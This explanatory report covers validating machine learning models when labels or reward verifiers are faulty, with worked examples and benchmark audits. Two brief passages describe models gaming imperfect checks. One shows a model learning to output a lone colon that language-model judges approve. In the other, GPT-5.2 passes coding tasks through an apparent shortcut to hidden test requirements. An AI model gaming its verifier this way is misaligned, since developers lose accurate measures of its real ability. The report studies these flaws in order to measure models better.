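# Validating machine learning models when training labels or reward signals are known to be wrong

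## What does it mean to know that a training signal is wrong?

Machine learning fits a computer model to examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. In supervised learning, the most common form, each example pairs a case, such as a photograph or a loan application, with a label, the answer the model should give. A training program adjusts the model until its outputs closely match the labels. Validation checks whether the trained model does its job, and much of it involves comparing the model's outputs with further labels.

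Those further labels must come from cases the model was not trained on, because a model can score well on training cases by memorising them. Runestone Academy's *The Data Split* describes how developers divide their data into a training set for fitting models, a validation set for choosing among them, and a test set for the final report. The test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting* describes a researcher with 900 training items and 100 test items whose method scores 64% against a rival's 68%. The researcher changes a setting, gets 62%, keeps experimenting, and reports 77% after eight experiments. With only 100 test items, chance alone easily moves a score by four or five points, and the researcher has reported the best of several scores.

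Splitting data into training, validation and test sets doesn't protect against wrong labels. All three sets usually come from the same labeled data, so a fault in how people labeled it affects all three. According to *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, it is a common fallacy to believe that test labels are correct as long as they come from the same distribution as the training labels.

The true label is the answer one wants the model to predict, whether or not anyone has observed it, and the observed label is the one in the data. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses "risk" for the probability that a model's output differs from the true label, and "disagreement rate" for the probability that it differs from a possibly faulty observed label. Anyone with a test set can estimate the disagreement rate, but a hospital or a bank wants to know the risk.

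### Rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some procedure gives the output a numerical score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For language models, the procedure is often a verifier, which is a program or second model that marks outputs right or wrong. A typical verifier is a set of unit tests for computer code. Where no such check exists, developers often train a reward model on human or machine preferences and use it to score outputs.

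*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to train a model with a verifier. The model writes several answers to the same question, the verifier gives each a 1 or a 0, and the program computes each answer's "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four passes, its advantage is about +1.7 and the others get about −0.6 each, so training favours the answer that passed, and does so equally whether that answer is right or wrong.

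The proxy reward is the score that training raises, and the true reward is the score that would express what the designers want. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, points out that defining the true reward is itself a decision. If the designers want sound reasoning, a correct final answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive, an output that earns a reward it does not deserve. A false negative is a good output that the verifier rejects.

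Labels are normally fixed before training begins, but a verifier scores whatever the model currently produces, so its error rates can change as the model changes.

### Kinds of error

Random error is equally likely in every case. For example, a clerk typing up paper forms might hit the wrong key on one form in fifty, whatever the form says. A reward has random error when the verifier reverses its verdict with a fixed probability, regardless of the output. Researchers often create this kind of error deliberately by flipping rewards at a chosen rate.

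Class-conditional error depends only on the true class of a case. For example, a home pregnancy test might miss 5% of pregnancies and give a false alarm to 1% of women who are not pregnant, with the same two rates for everybody. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to rewards, describing a verifier by its false positive rate and its false negative rate. It requires the two rates to add up to less than one, since otherwise the verdict is either unrelated to correctness or inversely related to it. In the extreme case of one-sided error, positives can appear in the data as negatives, but negatives never appear as positives. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) treats this case at length. A test server that crashes at random and counts each crash as a failed program makes one-sided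 errors, because correct programs sometimes lose their reward and incorrect ones never gain it.

Systematic error depends on features of the case. If a teacher takes marks off for untidy handwriting, a model trained on scans of those essays can learn to do the same. A test set marked by the same teacher would then count the model's copied errors as correct. Verifiers also make systematic errors. A checker that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", and Gupta and Joshi cite language-model judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon. A model in training can learn to avoid the rejected format or to produce the colon. It can't learn to avoid or exploit random error in this way, because no feature of the response predicts when the error will occur.

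People who label data can make both random and systematic errors in one sitting. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) distinguishes annotators' random slips from their mistakes on cases that humans find hard to classify. The slips are probably easy to fix, while the other mistakes depend on the case and look harder to fix.

A proxy label measures a different quantity from the intended one. Someone who ranks restaurants by the length of the queue outside may count every queue correctly, and recounting would not reveal that queue length is the wrong measure. A well-known real case is the use of health spending as a proxy for health need. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) distinguishes what the model has learned, what the data contain and what the real-world system requires, and observes that conventional evaluation mainly compares the model with the data.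 That comparison cannot detect the gap a proxy label creates between the data and the real requirement. The gap usually varies with features of the case (a restaurant with few tables has longer queues), so proxies tend to introduce systematic error.

Formal mathematics provides a similar example for rewards. The core of Lean, a program that checks proofs, can verify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't verify that the statement captures the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of five benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, some of which were vacuous statements.

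The research literature has other names for these kinds of error and uses them inconsistently. *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) uses "completely at random" for what this report calls random error, "at random" for class-conditional error, and "not at random" for error that also depends on features. Diochnos counts feature-dependent error as "at random" if it arises by chance, and uses "not at random" only for errors an adversary chooses. A claim that a method handles noise "at random" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the definition. There is also no safe default to assume, because Frénay and Kabán judged in 2014 that the literature had not settled which kind of noise is most realistic, or when.

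### Three states of knowledge

People say "we know the labels are wrong" with very different amounts of evidence. They may know only that errors exist, or they may also know how often errors occur, where they occur, or in which direction they skew the labels.

Sometimes all we know is that some labels are wrong, because a few mislabelled cases have come to light but nobody has counted the rest. If a model then disagrees with the observed labels on 20% of test cases, the score doesn't show why. The model could be wrong 20% of the time and the labels perfect, the model could be perfect and the labels have 20% random error, or the model could be wrong 12.5% of the time and the labels have 10% random error. Frénay and Kabán note that some authors think it impossible to detect label error without making assumptions, and they mention one statistical model of survey errors that has infinitely many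 equally good solutions. Evaluators can still trace how the labels were produced and stop presenting the score as accuracy. The obvious next step is an audited sample, which is a small set of cases, drawn by a known rule, whose labels someone checks by a more reliable method.

Knowing the rate allows correction, provided the errors are of a suitable kind. With random error, model and label disagree in two situations: the label is right and the model wrong, or the label is wrong and the model right. Write e for the label error rate, R for the model's risk and D for the disagreement rate. Adding the two situations gives

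D = (1 − e)R + e(1 − R) = e + (1 − 2e)R,

which is the relation in Diochnos. Turned round, it gives R = (D − e) / (1 − 2e). With D at 20% and e at 10%, the risk comes out at 12.5%.

Cai and colleagues do the same for rewards. They subtract the false positive rate from the observed reward and divide by one minus the sum of the two error rates. With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.3, an answer the verifier accepts gets a reward of 1.5, and one it rejects gets about −0.17. The expected reward is then 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, as it would be with a perfect verifier.

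An error rate does not show what kind of errors the labels contain. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hospital records carry a wrong diagnosis. If the errors are random, a perfect model scores about 90% against the labels. If all 100 come from night-shift staff who habitually record one illness as another, a model can learn the habit, score 100% and be wrong about 100 patients. If that model also makes 100 mistakes on other records, it disagrees with the labels on 10% of all records. The formula with e at 10% then gives a risk of zero, but the true risk is 20%.

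Estimates of the error rate can fail in the same way. Diochnos shows that if errors are random and the family of models contains the true rule, the lowest rate at which any model in the family disagrees with the labels equals the label error rate. With enough data, one can then estimate the error rate from the faulty labels alone. On the night-shift records, this method would give an estimate of zero if the family were rich enough to copy the habit. For rewards, Egashira and colleagues conclude from controlled experiments that the pattern of a verifier's errors, not their overall rate, determines how training turns out.

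It is possible to know the direction of a signal's errors without knowing how common they are. A shop may be sure that its theft log omits some thefts and contains no invented ones, but have no idea how many are missing. A detection model that overlooks a logged theft has therefore made an error, but one that flags an unlogged incident may be right. Rule-based checkers for mathematics also tend to miss correct answers rather than accept wrong ones. In figures that Gupta and Joshi collect, at least 99% of the answers such checkers accept are correct, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of the correct answers, so their rejections are worth rechecking.

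Cai and colleagues base a method on that asymmetry. They have a small language model recheck a random share of the rejected answers, and estimate the false negative rate from the results. That rate alone is enough to determine the direction of training. If it is 0.3, they give accepted answers a weight of +0.3 and rejected answers −0.7. Correct answers then average zero and incorrect answers average below zero, so the expected update points the same way as it would with the true reward. Only its size depends on the unknown false positive rate. This requires the rechecks to be reliable and the errors to be class-conditional. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real verifier errors can depend on content, in which case the correction uses an average rate and some bias remains.

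Knowing where the errors are makes more checks possible. A hospital that suspects the night shift's labels can evaluate the model separately on those records, relabel them first, and test whether the model's diagnosis changes with the hour of admission. With a verifier, one can sometimes find the errors by constructing correct answers and seeing which it rejects. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms and ran them through four configurations of widely used checkers. The configurations accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the rewrites. Since every rewrite was correct, each rejection was an error, and the form of the rewrite showed what had triggered it.

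### The three components of validation in SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the two other federal banking agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) for banks on 17 April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. It is not binding and does not cover generative AI. It conveniently divides model validation into three components.

- Conceptual soundness covers the model's design, including its assumptions, the judgments behind it and the selection of data, along with its construction and the testing done during development.
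- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with the corresponding "real-world outcomes".
- Ongoing monitoring evaluates whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change.

Outcomes analysis is only as reliable as the recorded outcomes. Suppose a bank's model predicts which borrowers will default, and a year later the bank checks the predictions against its ledger. Some branches have been moving struggling borrowers into new loans, and the ledger shows the old loans as repaid. Each time the model rated such a borrower as safe, the bank counts a success. In Diochnos's terms, the bank has measured a disagreement rate, and to infer the risk it needs to know something about the rate or location of the ledger's errors. The Federal Reserve's guidance lets a bank's approach to outcomes analysis vary with the data available, but that passage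 doesn't cover outcomes that are available but wrong. The closest provision is under model testing, where the guidance lists a critical assessment of data quality.

A reviewer of conceptual soundness can start without a single correct outcome. The reviewer can ask what event the entry "repaid" stands for, who makes the entry, whether that person's bonus depends on it, and which applicants have no outcome because the bank turned them down. The answers can reveal the rolled-over loans before anyone has counted them. They give the reviewer reasons to doubt the labels, but not an estimate of how large the error is. Parts of the review also depend on the labels themselves. Developmental testing usually uses the same ledger, and a benchmark model may too, in which case agreement between the two models proves little.

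The same distinction applies to monitoring. The bank can detect that its applicants have become younger or more indebted without knowing who will repay, but it needs outcomes it trusts to detect that the model's predictions have become worse.

In reinforcement learning, the closest thing to outcomes analysis is the reward curve, which plots average reward during training. A rising curve means that the verifier accepts more of the model's outputs. Egashira and colleagues could also plot the true reward because they trained on decimal arithmetic, where a program can compute the exact answer, and deliberately added the verifier's errors themselves. Developers who use an imperfect verifier because a perfect one is too expensive or impossible to build do not have a curve of the true reward.

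## Can a held-out set with the same errors still pick the better model?

Developers often use a validation set only to choose between models. They train several versions with different settings, or save copies of one model ("checkpoints") during training, and keep the one that scores highest. If every candidate's score is ten points too low, the same one still scores highest. According to *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), a validation set with the same kind of errors as the training data is typically the only option, because a clean one would need manual labelling.

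### When the perfect classifier still scores highest

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a theorem in support of this practice. They describe label errors with a noise matrix T, whose entry T<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that a case of true class i carries the observed label j. Here is an invented matrix for a set of wildlife photographs:

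| True class | Labelled wolf | Labelled dog | Labelled fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Fox | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label. If the three animals are equally common, the overall error rate is about 23%.

The theorem requires the errors to be class-conditional, so that the wolf row applies equally to sharp and blurred photographs of wolves. It also requires the matrix to be diagonally dominant, which means that the correct label is more likely than any single wrong one. A class with a row of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 can meet this condition even though most of its labels are wrong.

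Under these conditions, a perfect classifier has the highest possible accuracy on the noisy labels, equal to one minus the labels' error rate. For photographs of wolves, answering "wolf" agrees with the label 60% of the time, "dog" 30% and "fox" 10%. Since the errors don't depend on anything else in the picture, no classifier can tell which wolves are mislabeled, so always answering "wolf" gives the highest accuracy. The same argument applies to the other rows, so the perfect classifier scores about 77% and every other classifier scores less.

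Chen and colleagues also show that a classifier close to this maximum must be close to perfect. Its true error is at most its distance from the maximum divided by the smallest difference between a diagonal entry and another entry in the same row. In the wildlife matrix that difference is 0.3, so a classifier three percentage points below the maximum is wrong on at most 10% of cases.

A real validation set is finite, so its score also varies by chance. For n noisy cases, Chen and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured accuracy exceeds the model's long-run accuracy on noisy labels by no more than

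√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 1,000 cases and δ at 0.01, this comes to 0.048. The guarantee covers one model, fixed before anyone looks at the validation set. It limits only overestimates and does not directly bound accuracy on the true labels. If a developer compares 50 models and wants 99% confidence about all of them at once, the same calculation gives 0.065.

The theorem also assumes that one of the models under consideration is a perfect classifier. Chen and colleagues set aside as trivial the case where the features don't fully determine the true label. This case is normal for a bank, because two borrowers with identical applications can end up differently. Even when a perfect classifier is possible, developers usually have to choose between imperfect models, which the theorem does not rank. In each of the next three examples, model A is truly better than model B.

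### Random error narrows the gap

Suppose 20% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong, independently of everything else, and model A is right on 90% of cases and model B on 85%. Diochnos's relation between the disagreement rate D and the risk R is D = e + (1 − 2e)R, where e is the label error rate. It gives measured accuracies of 74% for A and 71% for B. Model A still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from five points to three because the relation multiplies every difference in risk by 1 − 2e, which is 0.6 here.

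*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) gives the corresponding factor as 1 − ce/(c − 1) for c classes and error rate e, when every wrong label is equally likely. With ten classes, the factor is 0.78 at 20% error and stays above zero until the error rate reaches 90%. Below that rate, any set of models keeps its true order, whether or not one of them is perfect.

A narrower gap takes more data to detect. Chance variation falls with the square root of the number of cases, so at an error rate of e, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many cases as with correct labels. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% error and 25 times as many at 40%. In the example, 1,000 cases are too few for Chen and colleagues' bound to guarantee the right choice, because its 4.8-point allowance exceeds the three-point gap.

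Collecting several labels per case also helps. If three annotators independently mislabel 20% of cases each, their majority vote is wrong on only 10.4%, and the five-point gap shows up as about four points. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, studied how to choose training settings using only crowdworkers' labels. Their selection rules include scoring a model against combined labels and scoring how well it predicts each worker's own answers. They conclude that such rules are effective, based on tests across 13 training methods and 35 real datasets. They also reviewed 15 earlier studies and found none that tuned its settings systematically on noisy crowd labels. Many used default settings, which can change the result of a comparison. On one dataset, a method that ranked ninth with default settings ranked first after tuning on clean labels.

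### One-sided error can reverse the order

Suppose half the patients in a validation set have an infection, and the hospital's records miss 40% of the infections but contain no false positives. The noise matrix has rows (0.6, 0.4) for infected patients and (0, 1) for the others, so the errors are class-conditional and the matrix is diagonally dominant.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients it identifies | 95% | 70% |
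| Uninfected patients it clears | 80% | 95% |
| True accuracy | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy on the observed labels | 69.5% | 74.5% |
| Balanced accuracy on the observed labels | 76.8% | 73.2% |

Model B scores five points higher than model A on the observed labels, but it is really five points worse. The errors in the records make the two kinds of mistake count differently. Each false alarm lowers agreement with the records by one case. Each missed infection lowers it by only 0.2 cases on average, because a model matches the record 60% of the time when it detects an infection and 40% of the time when it misses one. Model A's score falls more because its mistakes are mostly false alarms.

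The example is consistent with Chen and colleagues' theorem, because a perfect model would score 80% on these labels, higher than either A or B. But the theorem establishes only that a perfect model gets the highest score, so the higher-scoring of two imperfect models may still be worse. A larger validation set would only make the wrong ranking more certain. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) likewise finds that ordinary classification error is no longer robust once the probability of a wrong label depends on the class.

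Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracies on cases labelled positive and cases labelled negative, ranks the models correctly in this example. Class-conditional error multiplies the gap between each model's balanced accuracy and 50% by the same factor, here about 0.71, so model A stays ahead. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues with first showing that the model with the lowest balanced error (one minus balanced accuracy) on corrupted labels also has the lowest on clean ones. The same holds for AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. According to a later revision of *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013), Menon and colleagues also proved that balanced error is the only measure built from the two classes' error rates that has this property regardless of the noise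 rates and class proportions.

Balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight, which may not be what the user wants. If only 1% of patients are infected, the model with the best balanced accuracy may not have the best overall accuracy. The method also relies on the errors being class-conditional, so the guarantee no longer holds if the records miss mild infections more often than severe ones.

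### Errors that a model can copy

Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans come from a mobile unit whose software records every diagnosis wrongly, and these scans carry a visible stamp. The other 900 labels are correct. Model A ignores the stamp and is right on all 100 of the unit's scans and 800 of the others. Its true accuracy is 90%, but its measured accuracy is 80%. Model B has learned to give the wrong answer whenever it sees the stamp, and it is right on 850 of the other scans. Its true accuracy is 85%, but its measured accuracy is 95%.

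The overall error rate is only 10%, half that of the first example, yet the worse model now appears to be 15 points better. Toner and Storkey call label noise "class-preserving" if, for every kind of case, the most likely observed label is also the most likely true label. Random error at 20% meets this condition, but the mobile unit's labels violate it on every stamped scan. Collecting more scans from the same sources won't help, because they will be mislabeled in the same way.

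In *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, Cook and Klawa (2025) added artificial systematic errors to a training set and applied the same errors to the validation set. The models appeared to perform well even when up to 25% of the labels were wrong. The text doesn't identify the dataset or model or give exact accuracies, so the experiment demonstrates the effect but doesn't show how large it is likely to be elsewhere. Cook and Klawa also cite *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* as evidence that the problem occurs in real benchmarks. On their reading, large models often looked more accurate than small ones because the large ones had learned to reproduce systematic labelling flaws.

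Herde and colleagues describe a method by Inouye and colleagues (2017) for detecting models that copy label errors. The method adds artificial errors of the suspected kind to the training labels and leaves the validation labels unchanged. A model that readily learns such errors also learns the artificial ones, and so loses accuracy on the validation set. The method did better than standard cross-validation, but it needs an estimate of the error pattern.

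Letting a program pick out the validation cases that look correctly labelled can bias the validation set. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) tested three ways of selecting such cases on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes: by training loss, by clustering and by similarity to neighbouring cases. All three resulting sets were worse than a randomly drawn noisy set at guiding the correction of training labels. The selected sets also gave a biased picture of the data. The experiment tested label correction rather than the choice between finished models, but the bias is a problem for both. For instance, a rule that keeps cases with low loss favours those that the model producing the losses already handles well.

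If a reliable expert has limited time, it makes sense to start with the cases on which the two models disagree. Where the models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the true label can't affect which is better. In the example of the mobile unit, with two possible diagnoses, the models disagree on 150 to 250 of the 1,000 scans. Relabelling those would be enough to show that model A is ahead by 50 cases.

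### Memorised labels and early stopping

Neural networks can also memorise individual wrong labels. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which networks fitted an entire training set no matter what share of its labels was wrong. Such a network has memorised, for example, that one particular photograph of a deer goes with the label "horse". Its training accuracy is 100%, but it performs badly on new photographs.

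Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy dataset that has only eight possible inputs and a 25% chance of a wrong label. With eight training cases in their example, a classifier can match every label, and its true accuracy is 75%. With 32 training cases, the same input appears several times with conflicting labels, so no classifier can match them all. The best possible training accuracy falls to 75%, but the classifier that achieves it has learned the majority label for each input and is right every time. Most real datasets are too small for their networks to learn the majority labels this way.

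Networks tend to learn simple, correct patterns before they memorise individual errors, so the best version of a model often appears partway through training. Early stopping is meant to keep that version. After each pass through the training data (an "epoch"), the program measures the model's accuracy on the validation set and saves the model if its accuracy is the highest so far. Training ends after a set number of epochs without improvement.

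A held-out set with noisy labels can still pick the better checkpoint. If the errors are random, memorising wrong training labels doesn't help a model predict the held-out ones, so validation accuracy falls as the model memorises more. Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 noisy training images set aside for validation. When 40% of the labels were wrong uniformly at random, the network's true accuracy was 74.2% at the end of training and 90.1% at the checkpoint with the best noisy validation score. When the errors were between similar classes, such as deer labelled as horses, the figures at the same 40% error rate were 79.5% and 89.1%. The benefit was much smaller for training methods that already resist memorisation. With one of these, at 40% uniform error, the last checkpoint was slightly better than the selected one.

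Another test used Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing images with naturally occurring label errors. A checkpoint chosen with 14,000 clean labels was 69.0% accurate, compared with 69.1% for one chosen with 14,000 noisy labels. At least for that dataset and method, clean validation labels were no better for choosing a checkpoint.

Toner and Storkey likewise report that early stopping on noisy labels worked across several datasets and six loss functions, including under kinds of noise that their theory doesn't cover. They do not expect it to fix systematic error. In their example, a random amount between 0 and 1 is added to numerical targets in both the training and validation data. A model trained on these targets will tend to predict values that are too high, and checking it against the validation set won't reveal the error.

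Some methods avoid validation labels altogether. Label Wave, proposed in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025), counts the training cases whose predictions change from one check to the next, smooths the count, and stops training near its first minimum. In the reported experiments, which include human labelling errors at rates of about 40%, the selected models were close to the best test accuracy reached at any point in training. Such rules still have settings that someone has to choose. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) compared 16 stopping rules that need neither clean labels nor held-out data, but ranked them using clean labels. The paper acknowledges that this may have favoured the winner and that it did not test choosing a rule with noisy labels, as a practitioner would have to do.

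### Choosing checkpoints for medical images

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, measured how much accuracy is lost by choosing checkpoints on noisy labels. They trained models on seven medical datasets, using ordinary training and ten methods designed for noisy labels. For each model, they recorded the best test accuracy at any epoch, the test accuracy of the checkpoint that scored highest on noisy validation labels, and the average test accuracy over the last few epochs. The best-epoch figure slightly overstates accuracy because it is the highest of many scores on the same test set.

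These are the results for ordinary training, averaged over three runs. The first two rows use PathMNIST, a set of colorectal tissue images to which Ma and colleagues added errors. The other three datasets have errors from real labelling.

| Dataset and errors | Best checkpoint | Chosen on noisy labels | Last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, 50% random | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| PathMNIST, 50% dependent on the image | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
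| DRTiD, retinal images | 61.5% | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| Kaggle DR+, retinal images | 70.7% | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 43.1% | 34.3% | 37.1% |

On PathMNIST, noisy validation picked a checkpoint within a point of the best one under both kinds of error. This is encouraging because the errors in the second row depend on the image. Ma and colleagues used a trained network to find plausible wrong labels for each one. Those errors harmed the best available checkpoint much more than they harmed the choice between checkpoints, so a developer who looked only at how well selection worked would miss the larger loss.

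Noisy validation also helped on the two retinal datasets, but the shortfall from the best checkpoint grew to between two and four points. On CheXpert the shortfall was almost nine points, and the chosen checkpoint did worse than the average of the last epochs. This second result is uncertain because the chosen checkpoint's accuracy varied by about three points between runs. But the chosen checkpoint also did worse than the last-epoch average with three of the ten specialised methods.

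A difference between CheXpert's training and test labels may explain this. Software extracted the training labels from radiologists' written reports, and Ma and colleagues followed the usual practice of counting every uncertain finding as absent. Eight radiologists labelled the test images separately, and a finding they marked "uncertain likely" counted as present. If the validation labels followed the same rule as the training labels, a checkpoint that had learned to call uncertain findings absent would have gained validation accuracy and lost test accuracy. Ma and colleagues did not test this explanation.

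## How can true performance be estimated when the labels are wrong?

The most direct approach is to find the wrong labels and correct them before scoring the model. Checking every label by hand usually costs too much, so developers often use a program to pick out the suspicious ones.

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2021) describes a popular method of this kind. For photographs labelled "dog" or "wolf", it works as follows:

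1. Split the photographs into five parts. Train a model on four parts and use it to give each photograph in the fifth a probability for each class. Rotate the parts until every photograph has probabilities from a model whose training left it out.
2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among the photographs carrying its label. Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "wolf".
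3. Count the likely true classes. A photograph labelled "dog" with a wolf probability of 0.7 counts as a wolf labelled "dog". One with a wolf probability of 0.55 reaches neither threshold and stays out of the count.
4. Scale the counts up to cover all the photographs. The mismatched pairs, such as wolves labelled "dog", give the estimated number of errors.
5. Rank the photographs by the probability of their own label minus the highest probability of any other label. If step 4 gave 50 errors, flag the 50 photographs at the bottom and have people check them.

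The estimate in step 4 assumes class-conditional error. The method also uses a model trained on the labels it is meant to check. On the mobile unit's stamped scans, that model would give the wrong diagnosis a high probability, and the program would flag nothing. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, explain that systematic errors are hard to detect because the data "appear self-consistent".

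Zhang and colleagues' program starts from a few cases that experts have checked and searches for the smallest set of label changes that would make a retrained model get those cases right. They tested it on German loan decisions that earlier work had suspected of bias against applicants aged 25 or under. They trained a classifier on older applicants and treated its predictions as the truth. By that standard, 96 of 340 labels were wrong. With 40 checked cases, half of them from young applicants, the program was better than three other methods at finding the wrong labels. The checked cases probably need to include some from the affected group, but a developer may not know which group that is.

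In *AQuA* (2023), Goswami, Sanil and colleagues added label errors to popular datasets and tested four methods of detecting them, using a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Confident learning usually came last. It scored between 43 and 48 on CIFAR-10, against 68 to 94 for the other three, but came first on credit-card fraud records with class-dependent errors. The methods generally did worse when errors depended on the class or the individual case than when they were spread evenly. Goswami and colleagues did little tuning, partly because developers who don't know where the errors are can't check whether tuning helps.

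People still have to check the flagged cases, and some take longer than others. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2022) ranks cases by how improbable the label is under a model's predictions, minus the model's uncertainty about the case. A sharp picture of a cat labelled "ship" ranks above a blurred picture of an animal labelled "deer", because several annotators may have to look at the blurred one before they agree. In simulations, checking cases in this order corrected labels up to four times as efficiently as choosing them at random.

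### Errors in ten well-known test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Five online workers reviewed each flagged label that was checked, and it counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors. The estimated error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches, and averaged at least 3.3%. For ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 labels, or about 6%.

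As Goswami and colleagues point out, reviewing only the flagged cases shows how many flags are right but not how many errors the program missed. In a separate check of ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review one random flagged image and one random unflagged image from nearly every class. The experts found problems with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since the program had left 89% of the images unflagged, this raises the estimated error rate from 6% to nearly 20%.

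Much of that increase depends on what counts as an error. In more than half of the unflagged problem cases, both the given label and the proposed alternative were correct, as with a picture labelled "hamster" that also shows a cup. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images clearly belonged to the alternative class instead.

Northcutt and colleagues also compared 34 ImageNet models before and after correcting the labels. The ranking on the whole test set hardly changed, but the ranking on the mislabelled images alone nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, fell from 1st to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to 1st. Cook and Klawa's interpretation that large models often looked better because they had learned labelling flaws therefore fits the mislabelled images but not the whole test set.

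To simulate a dataset with more errors, Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled images at random. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when mislabelled images with a clear correction made up 9% of the set instead of 2.9%. This simulation assumes that the additional errors in a worse dataset would resemble the ones the program found, but they may not, because the program can only find errors that its own model didn't reproduce. The corrected subset may also favour some models over others, since it includes an image only if workers accepted the program's proposed label.

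### Which cases the auditors checked

More recent audits have covered benchmarks for language models. SWE-bench gives a model a description of a bug in real open-source software and grades its fix with hidden unit tests. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers screen the problems and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many of those 500 are faulty too.

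For that audit, OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

The 59.4% applies to the 138 audited problems, not to the whole benchmark. Tests that reject correct work cause failures, so a sample of failures contains an unusually large share of them. Since 59.4% of 138 is 82, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16.4%) are faulty. The other 362 may contain faults of the opposite kind, such as tests so lenient that wrong answers pass.

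Some passes also appear to have been undeserved. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible as written. In one case, its chain of thought mentioned the software's release notes, which describe a parameter that the tests required but the task didn't. These passes count as successes, so an audit of failures would miss them.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 tasks. Software agents supervised by a researcher then reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a panel of engineers reviewed the same tasks and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

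This audit is broader than the earlier one because the filter screened every task. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the agents' figure. But nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth, so the audit doesn't measure how many faults the filter missed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* quotes an informal audit of the whole set that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. That category excludes tasks whose tests are too lenient, so the two results may be compatible.

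The estimated error rate in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, rose after further review. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, with human review to follow. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Together, these were 42% of the original 350.

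A random sample should have given roughly the right error rate in 2024. Much of the gap between the two reviews is most likely due to errors the first reviewers missed, although the benchmark changed in between and the reviews may have counted different things as errors. Random selection makes the audited cases representative, but an expert who spends an hour on a problem that takes days to solve can still easily overlook a mistake. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements, adds that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar.

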